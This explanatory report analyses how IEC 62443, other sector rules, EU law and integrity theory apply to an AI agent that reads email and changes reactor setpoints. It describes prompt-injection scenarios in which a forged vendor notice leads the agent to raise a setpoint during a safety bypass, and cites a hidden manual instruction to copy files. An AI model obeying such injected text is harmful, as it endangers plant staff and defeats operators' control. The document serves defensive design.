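| Timely response to events | Would staff notice a misbehaving agent in time to act? |
| Resource availability | Could the agent's queries overload a controller? |

None of the seven foundational requirements covers whether the agent's decisions are good. Part 3-2, however, defines a security level as a measure of confidence that a system, zone or conduit has no vulnerabilities and works as intended. By that definition, a zone containing a model that might follow an instruction in any email could hardly achieve a high level, though it might still meet every requirement that Part 3-3 lists for security level 3.

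### Dividing up the invented plant

Under Part 3-2, the owner first identifies the system under consideration, including its perimeter and every access point. The owner then estimates the worst that could happen if someone compromised the system, and divides it into zones and conduits. If the initial risk is more than the owner will tolerate, assessors examine each zone and conduit in detail. They list threats and vulnerabilities, estimate the consequences and likelihood of each threat without protection, and set a target security level. They then consider existing countermeasures and identify further ones if the remaining risk is too high. The managers responsible for the process must approve the result.

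The standard also requires control assets to be in different zones from business systems, with either logical or physical separation. Safety-related assets should be in different zones from other control assets. If that is impossible, the whole combined zone counts as safety-related, much as mixed software does under IEC 61508 when the developer cannot show independence. Maintenance laptops and other temporarily connected devices should have their own zones, as should wireless devices and devices that connect through external networks.

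The chemical company might arrive at these zones:

| Zone | Contents | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Email, purchasing, the agent's server | SL 1 | Office computers cannot move plant equipment |
| Site operations | Historian | SL 2 | False data could mislead operators |
| Process control | Operator screens, reactor controllers | SL 2 | An attacker could upset the reactor, but the SIS would shut it down |
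| Safety | SIS sensor, logic solver and shut-off valve | SL 3 | This is the last automatic protection |
| Maintenance laptops | Laptops for testing and configuring the SIS | SL 3 | They can reach the SIS |

The security level (SL) targets are illustrative, since a real owner would derive them from a risk assessment. They are consistent with *IEC 62443*, an online engineering guide, which puts most industrial zones at SL 2 and suggests that safety-critical ones may need SL 3. According to Rockwell Automation, a conduit must meet at least the higher level of the zones it joins, so the agent's path from the office to the process control system would need SL 2. The model supplier's servers are on an external network.

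Two of the reasons in the table stop being true once the company installs the agent. An office computer can now move plant equipment, because the agent's server holds an account that can change setpoints. The process control zone can no longer rely fully on the SIS, because the agent also drafts the requests to bypass it. The company should therefore repeat the risk assessment for both zones, even though it has added no equipment to the process control zone.

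The company must also decide how to classify the agent under IEC 62443. The series does not settle this, and four classifications are plausible.

### The agent as a component

The simplest approach is to treat the agent as a software application inside one zone. The agent would have to meet Part 4-2's requirements for software applications, its supplier would follow Part 4-1, and the zone's target security level would apply to it. This works well for AI that operates within a single zone, such as a model built into a control product that tunes loops using data from that zone.

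It works badly for the maintenance agent, whose main risk lies in crossing between zones. Part 4-2 makes protecting a zone's boundary a requirement for network devices. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR* covers a software product for plant supervision, so its compliance table marks zone boundary protection "Not Applicable". That is reasonable for a conventional application behind a firewall, but if a certifier assessed the agent the same way, the certificate would not cover the agent's most important property.

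Moving the agent to another zone doesn't help. Part 3-3 restricts general-purpose communication between people, such as email, in control systems, so an agent that reads email is poorly suited to the process control zone. If the agent stays in the office zone, its setpoint commands leave the zone, and an assessment of the component alone would not cover them.

It is also unclear who the supplier is. The agent's software may come from one company and its model from another, while the plant's own engineers write its instructions and connect its tools. A Part 4-1 certificate for the software company would give little information about how the model was trained. In *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) review research on control through cloud services. They treat models that a cloud service trains or updates as safety-relevant software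 that needs validation, audit and a way to return to an earlier version. They list trustworthy update pipelines for AI as an open problem.

ELOT's draft amendment to Part 4-2, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), revises the requirements on cryptography, boot integrity and roots of trust (the keys or hardware on which other security checks rely). These measures can help show that a component is running the software its supplier released, but they cannot show that a released model will produce sensible setpoints.

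### The agent as a user

The series counts software processes and devices as users, alongside people, so the maintenance agent is a user of the process control system. The control system has to identify the agent, limit it to the permissions its work requires and record what it does. For example, the company could let the agent read every temperature but change only one setpoint.

How strict these controls are depends on the security level:

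| Requirement in Part 3-3 | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Identify and authenticate software processes | SL 2 |
| Be able to refuse access from untrusted networks unless someone in an assigned role approves it | SL 2 |
| Identify each software process uniquely | SL 3 |
| Be able to require two approvals for actions that could seriously affect the process | SL 4 |
| Be able to prove which software process took an action | SL 4 |

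The process control zone has a target of SL 2. At that level, the agent could share an account with a reporting program. Access from untrusted networks, which include the office network, would need approval, but the agent's individual setpoint changes would not.

Part 3-3 reserves its strictest controls for plants whose operators expect skilled, well-funded attackers, which is a poor match for the threat to the agent. Someone who wants to mislead the agent may need only an email account and a plausible vendor notice. Such an attacker has simple means and few resources, which corresponds to SL 2. The company would still be wise to adopt unique identities and double approval for the agent, either by setting a higher target for the relevant foundational requirements or by adding the two measures separately.

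Even strict access control gives little information about why an agent acts. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) describes traditional security models in which a user who has passed authentication at the perimeter is trusted inside it, and everyone is assumed to behave responsibly. An agent can authenticate legitimately and then act on behalf of someone who sent it an email. Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy* because an outsider tricks it into using its legitimate authority.

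Monitoring can catch some of these cases. Lauren Blocker, a cybersecurity sales executive at Rockwell Automation, recommends watching for unexpected changes to process variables, even when they come from authenticated accounts. Her advice appears in *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, an article by Labs in a food-industry magazine. Such monitoring would help most with unusual changes. The maintenance agent's job is to change setpoints during repairs, so a harmful change might look like ordinary work. An alarm might also come after the controller had acted.

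An assessor can still include the agent's own errors in the risk assessment, because Part 3-2 defines "threat source" broadly enough to cover situations that accidentally exploit a vulnerability. The assessment could therefore treat the agent as both a user to protect and a source of threats.

### The agent as part of a conduit

When the agent turns an email into a setpoint, it carries information from the office to the process control system, as a conduit does. If the agent is part of the conduit, the rules on restricted data flow apply to it. The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR5-SR-5-2*, an entry in a compliance database, summarises the main rule, which is to control communication at the zone boundary, block all traffic that has not been allowed, and raise an alarm on unauthorised attempts to cross. Stricter versions add an "island mode", which cuts a zone off from the others,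 and a "fail close" function, which blocks traffic if the boundary protection itself fails.

The agent does not fit the definition of a conduit well, because a conduit's channels are supposed to have common security requirements and the agent's channels have very different ones. Anyone can send it an email, while its historian link only reads data and its setpoint link can heat a reactor. Three conduits that meet at the agent would be a more accurate description.

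There is a more serious problem. Suppose an attacker forges a vendor notice to get the agent to raise the reactor's setpoint to 95 °C during a bypass:

1. The mail server delivers the notice, and the agent reads it with its normal permissions.
2. The agent looks up the reactor in the historian, using an account that can only read.
3. The agent sends the new setpoint from its registered address, with valid credentials and in an approved protocol.
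4. The firewall checks the sender, destination and protocol, finds nothing wrong and lets the command through.

Each step follows the rules, so none triggers an alarm. The conduit's rules cover who sends a message and by which protocol, but not why the agent sent it. This matters less for a conventional program, because engineers can read its code to find the conditions under which it sends a given command. For an agent, those conditions include everything the model has read.

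Better filters would narrow the gap. Some industrial firewalls can allow reads and block writes, and Part 3-3 includes a requirement on input validation. A command checker that tracks the bypass could reject 95 °C until the bypass ends. But none of these controls establishes why a command was sent. Asking the agent to attach a reason would not help, since the reason would come from the same model that the forged notice had misled. The software around the model could record what the model had read and refuse setpoint changes after it had opened outside email. This rule would be useful, but the conduit requirements do not call for it, so an owner would have to add it.

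A conduit is supposed to protect the zones it connects, so treating the agent as part of the conduit also makes the model responsible for that protection. A component that instructions in an email can redirect should not have this role.

### A zone of its own

The remaining option is to give the agent its own zone and control every path in and out. Part 1-6, the newest document in the series, which IEC published in December 2025, covers the industrial internet of things, meaning plant equipment with built-in network connections. It notes that one such device can combine functions from several levels of the Purdue model, and that owners may have to define separate zones for such devices. A bridging agent similarly combines functions across levels, so Part 1-6 supports giving it a separate zone by analogy.

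Zentera's *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology* proposes a separate zone for agents. It argues that because inputs can manipulate a model, the controls should sit outside the agent, on the network path to the equipment. Zentera sells software for building such zones, but the argument does not depend on its product. In Zentera's hypothetical example, a maintenance agent at a chemical plant has access to the historian and reads an equipment manual with a hidden instruction to copy files from engineering workstations. The agent tries to comply but fails because no network route leads from its zone to a workstation.

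In the hypothetical plant, the agent's zone would need separate conduits for email, historian data, setpoints and the connection to the model supplier. The setpoint conduit could run through a command checker. The company could assume that the agent will sometimes be compromised and put its strongest protection on the conduits. Then it would not have to prove that the model has no vulnerabilities.

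This is the best of the four placements, and the company can combine it with treating the agent as a user of the control system, but some risks remain. Zentera's hypothetical attack fails because the agent never needed a route to the workstations. The maintenance agent needs a route to the setpoint, so the company built one, and an attacker could use it by forging a notice that specifies a wrong setpoint. Zentera considers an agent that writes setpoints a bad choice for a first deployment.

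The bypass request is another gap, because it reaches the SIS through a supervisor who signs it and a technician who carries it out. IEC defines a channel as a logical or physical link between assets, and a supervisor is not an asset. But Cisco describes conduits as physical, electronic or "process based", which could include a paper form. On that reading, the request would be part of a conduit into the safety zone and would need SL 3. The company would then have to check where each request came from and protect it against alteration. The broader reading seems safer, although the standard's definition does not clearly require it.

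Finally, the company must be able to disconnect the agent's zone without disturbing the plant. The IEC does not want security measures to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. If operators come to depend on the agent to keep the reactor stable, cutting it off during an attack could be dangerous. The plant therefore needs a way to run without the agent, and operators need to practise running it that way. Ali and colleagues list certifying such fallbacks as another open problem.

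### Why SL and SIL cannot be converted

Each SIL corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. An SL has no probability attached, so SL 3 is not the security equivalent of SIL 3, even though both scales go up to 4.

The reactor example shows why no conversion table could work. In the earlier calculation, a SIL 2 shut-off limited runaway reactions to one every 5,000 years, which was just tolerable. The calculation assumes that overheating does not make the shut-off more likely to fail.

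If an attacker can raise the setpoint and change the trip limit at the same time, the shut-off will fail during every such attack, however reliable its hardware is. One successful attack every 200 years would cause runaway reactions 25 times as often as the company tolerates. Replacing the SIL 2 shut-off with a SIL 3 one would not change this, because the new one would use the same altered trip limit.

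Raising the safety zone from SL 2 to SL 3 should make the attack less likely to succeed, but the series does not specify by how much. An owner may include a numerical estimate of the likelihood of attack in the risk assessment. That estimate would apply to one plant at one time, and a new attack technique could quickly make it obsolete without changing the security level.

### Coordinating safety and security work

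Because the scales do not convert, a plant needs another way to combine the two kinds of assessment. IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. The IEC wrote it partly because safety and security documents sometimes use the same words with different meanings, and it includes a table of these terms. Like TR 5469, it sets no requirements.

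Under this framework, safety and security specialists make separate risk assessments, which then become part of a higher-level risk assessment. A trade-off analysis deals with conflicts between the safety and security assessments. The report also recommends activities for each stage of a system's life and covers how to prepare for security incidents.

In the invented plant, someone is most likely to notice the dangerous combination during the higher-level assessment. A safety engineer might assess a wrong setpoint on the assumption that the SIS is working, and a security engineer might rate a forged vendor notice as a minor problem on the same assumption. They would have to compare their work to see that one agent can affect both the setpoint and the bypass. They might then agree to block all the agent's setpoint changes while any bypass is active.

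They would also have to settle some conflicts. Requiring two people to approve every setpoint change would make an attack harder, but it could delay an urgent correction. One compromise would be to require double approval only for changes by the agent that raise the temperature. Operators could still act alone in an emergency.

IEC treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as a safety matter and the prevention of malevolent and unauthorised actions as a security matter. This division is awkward for an agent, which can produce the same setpoint by misreading a genuine notice or by acting on a forged one. The safety and security teams might each reasonably assume that the other is responsible for the agent. The plant's managers should therefore name one person to answer for it in the higher-level assessment.

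### Is the series enough?

Practitioners disagree about how much AI changes. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), which develops the IEC 62443 series with the IEC, told Labs that a company following the series "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits allow only communication the owner has explicitly permitted, so the network will block any AI communication outside its zone that the owner has not allowed. Lee Coffey, a marketing manager at Rockwell Automation, likewise thinks AI does not fundamentally change how companies should manage cybersecurity.

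Labs also cites an IBM survey that seems to support these precautions. In 2025, 13% of the organisations surveyed reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those had lacked proper access controls for AI. This suggests that many companies have not taken basic precautions. It does not show that the precautions work, because the article gives no figure for how many organisations without a breach also lacked these controls. The breaches were also in business systems, not control systems.

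Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty points out that designers of older control systems did not have modern AI components or outside integrations in mind. The IEC acknowledges that much of the 62443 series predates the industrial internet of things, and that the series does not yet discuss zero trust, an approach that checks every request for access even when it comes from inside the network. Neither Tufts nor the IEC argues directly that the series fails for AI agents, since Tufts was talking about control systems and the IEC about connected devices. An old standard can still work, and the series' definitions of user, zone and threat are broad enough to include an agent.

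The four placements help show where each side is right. Reynolds's argument is strongest for a component that stays in one zone. If a model tunes a control loop and has no outside connection, nobody can send it a forged email, and its remaining mistakes are mostly a matter for functional safety. For an agent in its own zone, the argument also holds for forbidden routes, as Zentera's example shows.

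Reynolds's reassurance is much weaker for an agent that acts as a user with write permission or as a path between zones. Blocking whatever the owner has not allowed does not protect against misuse of permissions the owner has granted, and a bridging agent's job is to use those permissions. Reynolds was speaking of embedded AI, not of every agent, so a plant owner should not apply his reassurance to an agent that reads email and changes setpoints.

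His argument also depends on the owner knowing where the AI is. Zentera notes that in April 2026 Microsoft made agent functions the default Copilot experience in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for eligible subscribers. A computer in a plant office could therefore gain an agent through a routine update, with no purchase or review. Part 3-3 requires an inventory of control system components, but an inventory that lists only "Word" would not show the change. Blocker recommends keeping a detailed list of the software on each machine and allowing only approved applications to run. The list would have to record functions as well as names, since Word was already approved.

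The series is therefore a good basis for limiting what an agent can reach but a weak one for judging what it does within those limits. The drafting committee is updating parts of the series for emerging technologies, and Part 1-6 is meant to inform that work. Part 1-6 does not mention AI in its table of contents or list of abbreviations, but its advice on cloud services applies to an agent with a hosted model. Under that advice, the plant owner is responsible for deciding which risks are acceptable, even when another company runs the service, and should verify both at the start and continuously that the service performs as expected. If the supplier may replace the model at any time, the owner would need to test the agent again after every change.

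## Rules for connecting components in other industries and in law

Power grids, nuclear plants, military networks, aircraft and cars all have components that serve or connect systems of different criticality. The rules for assessing these components long predate AI agents and follow four patterns: assessing everything at the highest criticality level, letting data flow in only one direction, certifying a guard between the systems, or certifying the partitions that separate them.

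### Power grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are binding security rules for the high-voltage grid. Grid companies rate each control system as low, medium or high impact, depending on how badly its loss or misuse could disturb the grid. Medium- and high-impact systems on a network must sit inside an *electronic security perimeter*, which traffic may cross only at controlled access points.

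Under NERC's "high water mark" rule, a company may put systems with different ratings inside one perimeter, but it must protect all of them at the level of the most critical one. If a technician connects a printer to the network of a high-impact control system, the company has to manage the printer's patches, accounts and configuration to the high-impact standard. The unit of assessment is the perimeter with everything in it. The rule is simple to apply, but complying with it is expensive, so companies have good reason to keep unimportant devices out of the perimeter.

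Perimeter-based rules work less well for components between perimeters. NERC's *Reliability Standard CIP-005-6* exempts equipment associated with communication links between separate perimeters. That is sensible for a telephone company's routers, but a component that joins two perimeters could end up outside both. NERC's *CIP-002-7 Technical Rationale* (2021), a drafting document, covers something more similar to a bridging agent, namely shared computing infrastructure that hosts systems with different ratings. The document calls for companies to identify such infrastructure separately because it may carry more risk than any single system on it.

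An agent could also come under the CIP rules because of what it can do. NERC's definition of a *BES Cyber Asset* (BES stands for bulk electric system, the high-voltage grid) covers a device whose misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open circuit breakers would probably fit this definition, and the company would then have to bring the agent inside a perimeter. This is hard when the model runs on an outside supplier's servers.

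If the agent stays outside, its commands have to pass through an access point. NERC requires extra protection, including multi-factor authentication, for interactive remote access, which it defines as access by a person, excluding communication between systems. These controls would therefore probably not apply to an agent, even though it chooses its commands more like a remote engineer than a data link.

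### Nuclear plants

Operators of US nuclear plants must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) high assurance that their digital systems are protected against cyberattack. Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one way to do so, and the NRC (2023) announced the guide's first revision in the Federal Register. The guide is not binding. The NRC's *DG-5061, Revision 1*, a draft of that revision, explains that such guides describe methods acceptable to the NRC's staff.

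The guide's model architecture numbers its levels in the opposite order from the Purdue model. Level 4 is the most protected and contains the safety and security systems. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. Operators can enforce this with a data diode, a device with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other.

An assessor evaluates the protected level and the one-way diode as a unit. The assessor doesn't need to know how the computers on the receiving side behave, because they can't send anything back through the diode. A badly written or compromised analysis program may give wrong answers, but it cannot send a command to a safety system.

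In exchange, the operator gives up remote repair and remote control of the protected systems, which cannot even receive an acknowledgement that their data arrived. The systems still need software updates, which staff usually carry in on portable media, so the operator needs strict controls on the media as well.

One-way designs are also easiest to build in early. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) grades security zones by the importance of their functions, and finds that this work can begin as early as the system-level design phase. People usually add a bridging agent much later, when they already depend on the existing zones and links.

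### Military networks

Armed forces keep secret and unclassified information on separate networks but still need to move some of it between them. They do this with *cross-domain solutions*, which are controlled interfaces between networks of different classification. A cross-domain solution that transfers data automatically is often called a guard.

A typical guard ends the incoming connection, extracts the content and checks it against fixed rules. It then builds a new message from the approved content and sends that onward, so the original never crosses. US design principles call for filters that are redundant, independently implemented, always invoked and impossible to bypass. A single filter error should then not be enough to let a forbidden message through.

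Certification applies to the guard itself. In the United States, laboratories test the guard under a National Security Agency programme, and an official must separately authorise each installation. The assessment therefore covers the guard's hardware, operating system, filters and local rules, but not every program on the two networks.

Guards are expensive to develop and slow to change, because each new type of message needs new rules and further assessment. They work much better on simple formats. A position report with a dozen numeric fields is easy to check, but a word-processor file has many places to hide data, and free text may need a human reviewer.

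The command checker in the hypothetical chemical plant is a guard of this kind. It is well suited to checking a request to set one control loop to one temperature, because the format is fixed and the number has limits. Unlike a military guard, which mostly protects secrets, it has to assess physical effects that depend on the state of the reactor.

### Aircraft

Older aircraft had a separate computer for almost every function. Newer ones run many functions on shared computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics, which saves weight and wiring. The software standard DO-178C gives each function a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).

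ARINC 653 specifies how an operating system keeps aircraft functions of different criticality apart. Each partition gets its own memory and a fixed time window in a repeating schedule. Partitions exchange messages only through ports, which the system integrator connects in advance. If a maintenance-log program crashes or enters an endless loop, the flight display still gets its processor time.

DO-297, the guidance for integrated modular avionics, divides certification into separate acceptance of the partitioned platform, each application on it, the integrated system and its installation in the aircraft. It also covers changes and reuse, so a manufacturer can change one application without repeating all the work on the others. The software that enforces the partitions must meet at least the highest assurance level of any function it hosts. A Level D program can therefore remain at Level D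 beside a Level A program, but the operating system beneath them must be at Level A.

Partitioning wastes some processor time, because one program cannot freely use another's unused time window. The schedule and the port connections also become safety data that somebody has to verify. Partitioning does not catch wrong values, so if a program sends a wrong altitude through a permitted port, the receiving program has to handle the error.

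### Cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Ordinary quality management (QM) is enough for anything below A. The standard's rule on coexistence resembles the IEC 61508 rule for mixed software. Elements that share a component take the highest ASIL among them unless the developer shows *freedom from interference*, which means that a failure in one element cannot cascade into another and violate a safety requirement. Developers check whether elements could interfere with each other through timing, memory or the exchange of information.

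ISO 26262 also allows *decomposition*, in which two elements share one safety requirement. An ASIL D requirement can be split into C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be independent, with no cascading failures and no common cause that disables both. The developer saves some effort on the elements but has to build two of them and analyse their dependence. Integration still has to follow the original ASIL.

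The D-plus-QM split suggests how to treat an agent. Suppose unintended acceleration is an ASIL D hazard. A complicated program developed under ordinary quality management could choose the engine's torque, while a simple ASIL D monitor cuts the torque whenever it exceeds what the driver asked for. The assessor doesn't rely on the complicated program for safety, so nobody has to prove that it works.

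An agent with a command checker could have the same structure, but only if the checker could prevent the hazard alone, using its own information. If the checker relied on the agent's report of whether a safety function was bypassed, one mistake by the agent could make both fail. B plus B would be a poor choice for two agents built on the same model, because both would share the model's faults.

### What European law assesses

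The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers new and substantially modified machines. The AI Act covers AI systems more broadly, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both laws in July 2026. Most of the provisions that matter for an agent do not yet apply in December 2026:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| New definition of "safety component" in the AI Act | 27 July 2026 |
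| Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk uses, such as safety components in electricity and water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

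The 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force until 20 January 2027. Industry groups tried to delay parts of its replacement. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) sought more time for the cybersecurity requirements because the relevant standards were not expected until late 2026. The trade union confederation ETUC opposed that delay and another that industry wanted for outside assessment of AI. The July amendment granted neither delay.

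**Safety components.** The two laws use the term "safety component" differently. In the Machinery Regulation, it means a physical or digital component, including software, that is meant to fulfil a safety function and is sold separately. A component qualifies only if its failure would endanger people and the machine could work without it or with a normal component in its place. A command checker that a supplier sells to fulfil a safety function could qualify, but the maintenance agent would not, because nobody sells it for that purpose.

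The EU AI Act's amended definition also includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If the maintenance agent can raise the reactor to 120 °C during a bypass, a supplier's description of it as a productivity tool should not be enough to exclude it.

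Under the AI Act's product rules, an AI system that is a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs outside assessment under its own law, which depends on the equipment. The reactor vessel would probably count as pressure equipment, which stays directly under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Its motor-driven stirrer could count as machinery, which the July amendment moved to a separate regime. One agent could therefore fall under two sets of rules on the same reactor.

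The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. If such a system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A language model with fixed weights does not learn from the plant, but an agent that keeps notes may behave differently over time, and its supplier may replace the model. The definition matters only if the agent ensures a safety function. An agent that only changes setpoints would avoid this assessment under any definition, even if its mistakes were dangerous.

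The Machinery Regulation puts more of the responsibility on the manufacturer of the machine that receives a command. The manufacturer must design the machine so that connecting another device to it, or communicating with a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause such a situation. The machine must also record interventions in its software and changes to its configuration. These requirements would cover an agent's link to a machine even when the agent is not a safety component.

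When a machine runs with a protective device disabled, its mode selector must also disable all other control modes and allow hazardous functions only in reduced-risk conditions. A manufacturer that cannot meet all the conditions for this mode must provide other protection. Applied by analogy to the reactor example, the rule on disabling other control modes would have blocked remote setpoint changes while the SIS function was bypassed.

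**Substantial modification.** Someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in an assembly, the duties cover only that machine. A digital change can count, but only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The risk must also require either new protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or new measures for stability or mechanical strength.

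Connecting an agent to a machine would therefore probably be a substantial modification if the agent's setpoint changes meant that the machine needed a stricter shut-off function. It might not be if a command checker outside the safety system were enough. An owner could then add a risky agent and a modest checker without triggering a new assessment, and only the owner's own risk assessment would show whether that was justified.

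Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk AI system is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A plant owner who turns a general office agent into a high-risk system becomes its legal provider. Under the July amendment, the original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general-purpose agents have a reason to add this restriction to their terms, which would leave the owner responsible for a system it cannot inspect.

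The amendment also lists the technologies for which assessment bodies can seek designation. The list includes "agentic AI" by name, in a category for emerging technologies that no other code covers. The code describes an assessor's competence, not how to assess an agent.

### The four patterns applied to an agent

Some sectors use more than one pattern. The table sorts the rules by pattern and includes inferences about what would happen if a supplier replaced an agent's model.

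| Pattern | Rules that follow it | Would a new model reopen the assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise everything to the highest level | NERC's high water mark; ISO 26262 coexistence without freedom from interference | Yes, as a change to a component at the highest level |
| Allow one direction only | The nuclear levels in Regulatory Guide 5.71 | No, if the agent is on the receiving side |
| Certify the guard | Cross-domain solutions; ISO 26262 decomposition into D plus QM | No, unless the guard needs new rules or relied on the old model's behaviour |
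| Certify the partition | ARINC 653 and DO-297; ISO 26262 freedom from interference | Not for the other partitions, if resources and connections stay the same |

Raising every component to the highest level works only if each one can meet it. A printer can, at extra cost, but an agent cannot in functional safety, because no assessor could verify its model as SIL 2 or SIL 3 software. In security, the agent's server could satisfy every NERC requirement on accounts, patches and logs while the model still followed instructions in a forged email.

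The one-way pattern requires only that no return path exists, however the component behaves. A read-only agent on the office side satisfies it completely. An agent that writes setpoints cannot, because writing is a return path. An advisory agent satisfies it on the network, but a supervisor who acts on its advice carries information back, which a data diode cannot prevent.

A guard can work even if the sender is unreliable or hostile, provided it can detect harmful messages from their content and from information it obtains independently. The maintenance agent's setpoint requests could meet this condition if the guard reads the reactor's temperature and bypass status directly. New control logic would be much harder to check, because a short program can be correct in form but dangerous only in one rare state of the plant. The more freedom the agent has, the more of the process the guard must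 account for, and the harder the guard is to certify.

Partitioning protects against components affecting one another through shared memory, processor time and undeclared connections, and an agent can be confined this way. But the maintenance agent is dangerous mainly because of the connections its owner declared. As with independence under IEC 61508, the comparison with aircraft holds only if the owner freezes the agent's tool list and permissions.

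## Theory and probability of a shared agent

The rules for power grids, aircraft and military networks all restrict which components may influence which. From the 1970s onward, computer scientists defined such restrictions precisely enough to prove theorems about them. These theorems show where a bridging agent needs a trusted component beside it. Safety engineers' probability calculations show how much risk the agent adds if that component is missing or imperfect.

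### Biba's integrity model

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, examined how untrustworthy information could corrupt important data. Early research on military computers had mostly dealt with keeping secrets. One of the report's examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs may read it, but very few should be able to change it, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency.

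In Biba's model, every program and every item of data has an integrity level. The strict version has three rules:

- A program may read only data at its own level or higher.
- A program may write only data at its own level or lower.
- A program may call only programs at its own level or lower.

The write rule prevents direct sabotage, and the read rule prevents indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program does damage because someone fed it bad data.

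The maintenance agent in the invented plant cannot obey both rules. To read email, its level must be no higher than the email's. To write a setpoint, its level must be no lower than the setpoint's. Together these give:

level of setpoint ≤ level of agent ≤ level of email

Whatever the agent's level, the email would have to be at least as trustworthy as the setpoint, but anyone can send an email.

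MITRE proves the same result for chains of any length. If any series of permitted reads and writes can carry information from one item of data to another, the second item's level cannot be higher than the first's. Splitting the agent into one that summarises email and another that changes setpoints therefore doesn't help, because the summary is no more trustworthy than the email.

The report also describes two looser policies. One, the *low-water mark* policy, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy item it has read. The maintenance agent would lose its permission to change setpoints as soon as it opened an outside email. MITRE considered this awkward because a program can lose access to its own work and must restart to regain it. Restarting is easy for an agent, but the new copy must not inherit notes from the old one. Software that tracks the origin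 of each piece of data can apply the rule more selectively.

Under the *ring* policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but must itself check what it reads. This assumes that the program processes its inputs correctly, according to lecture notes from Purdue University. MITRE wanted program verification to establish that, but nobody can currently verify a language model this way. A command checker is a better candidate because it is small enough for engineers to verify. It reads an untrusted request, tests it against fixed limits and writes the setpoint. The policy thus permits an agent that reads email to affect setpoints, provided that a trusted program makes the final write.

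### Noninterference

Biba's rules govern permissions, but one part of a system can also influence another by routes that no permission covers. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced *noninterference*, a definition based on effects. Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later observes.

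The formal version compares two runs. Let α be a sequence of actions by all parts of the system, and let purge(α) be the same sequence without the actions of every part that must not influence part v. The system is secure for v if, for every α and every action a by which v observes the system:

output after α, then a = output after purge(α), then a

Nobody can check every sequence of actions, but an "unwinding theorem" reduces the task to checking three conditions on single steps. States that look the same to v must give v the same outputs. They must also still look the same to v after the same action is taken in each. An action by a part that is forbidden to influence v must not change how the state looks to v.

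By this definition, the agent can interfere with the plant's SIS through the reactor itself, even with no cable between the agent and the SIS. A network diagram would not show this interference. If the agent raises the reactor's setpoint to 120 °C, the SIS trips at 110 °C. Without that action, the reactor stays at 80 °C and the SIS does not trip.

Complete noninterference is too strict a requirement for a plant, because the process control system would also fail it. A more useful requirement is that the agent may cause the SIS to act but must not affect how the SIS responds to a given temperature. The agent's setpoint changes meet this requirement, but its bypass requests do not, because the SIS's response to 115 °C can depend on whether the agent earlier drafted a request.

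Rushby also treats policies that let one component influence another only through an intermediary. In an encryption device, for example, readable messages may reach the network side only through the encryption unit or a bypass for address headers. A plant could similarly require the agent to influence the control loop only through the command checker. The mathematics is easy to get wrong. Goguen and Meseguer's original treatment of intermediaries was incorrect, and Rushby had a computer check the proof of his theorem.

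Such a proof would establish that every command goes through the checker. The checker's limits could still be wrong, since Rushby notes that what the checker must do is a separate problem. Rushby's model also assumes that the machine always gives the same output for the same history, which is untrue of most agents. An analyst can avoid this difficulty by leaving the agent out of the model and treating its commands as arbitrary inputs, so that the proof covers anything the agent might send.

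### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", for a program tricked into misusing its own authority, comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The paper describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory so it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

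The compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs failed. A list of forbidden file names would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, a token that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but they could not give it one for the billing file because they would not have one.

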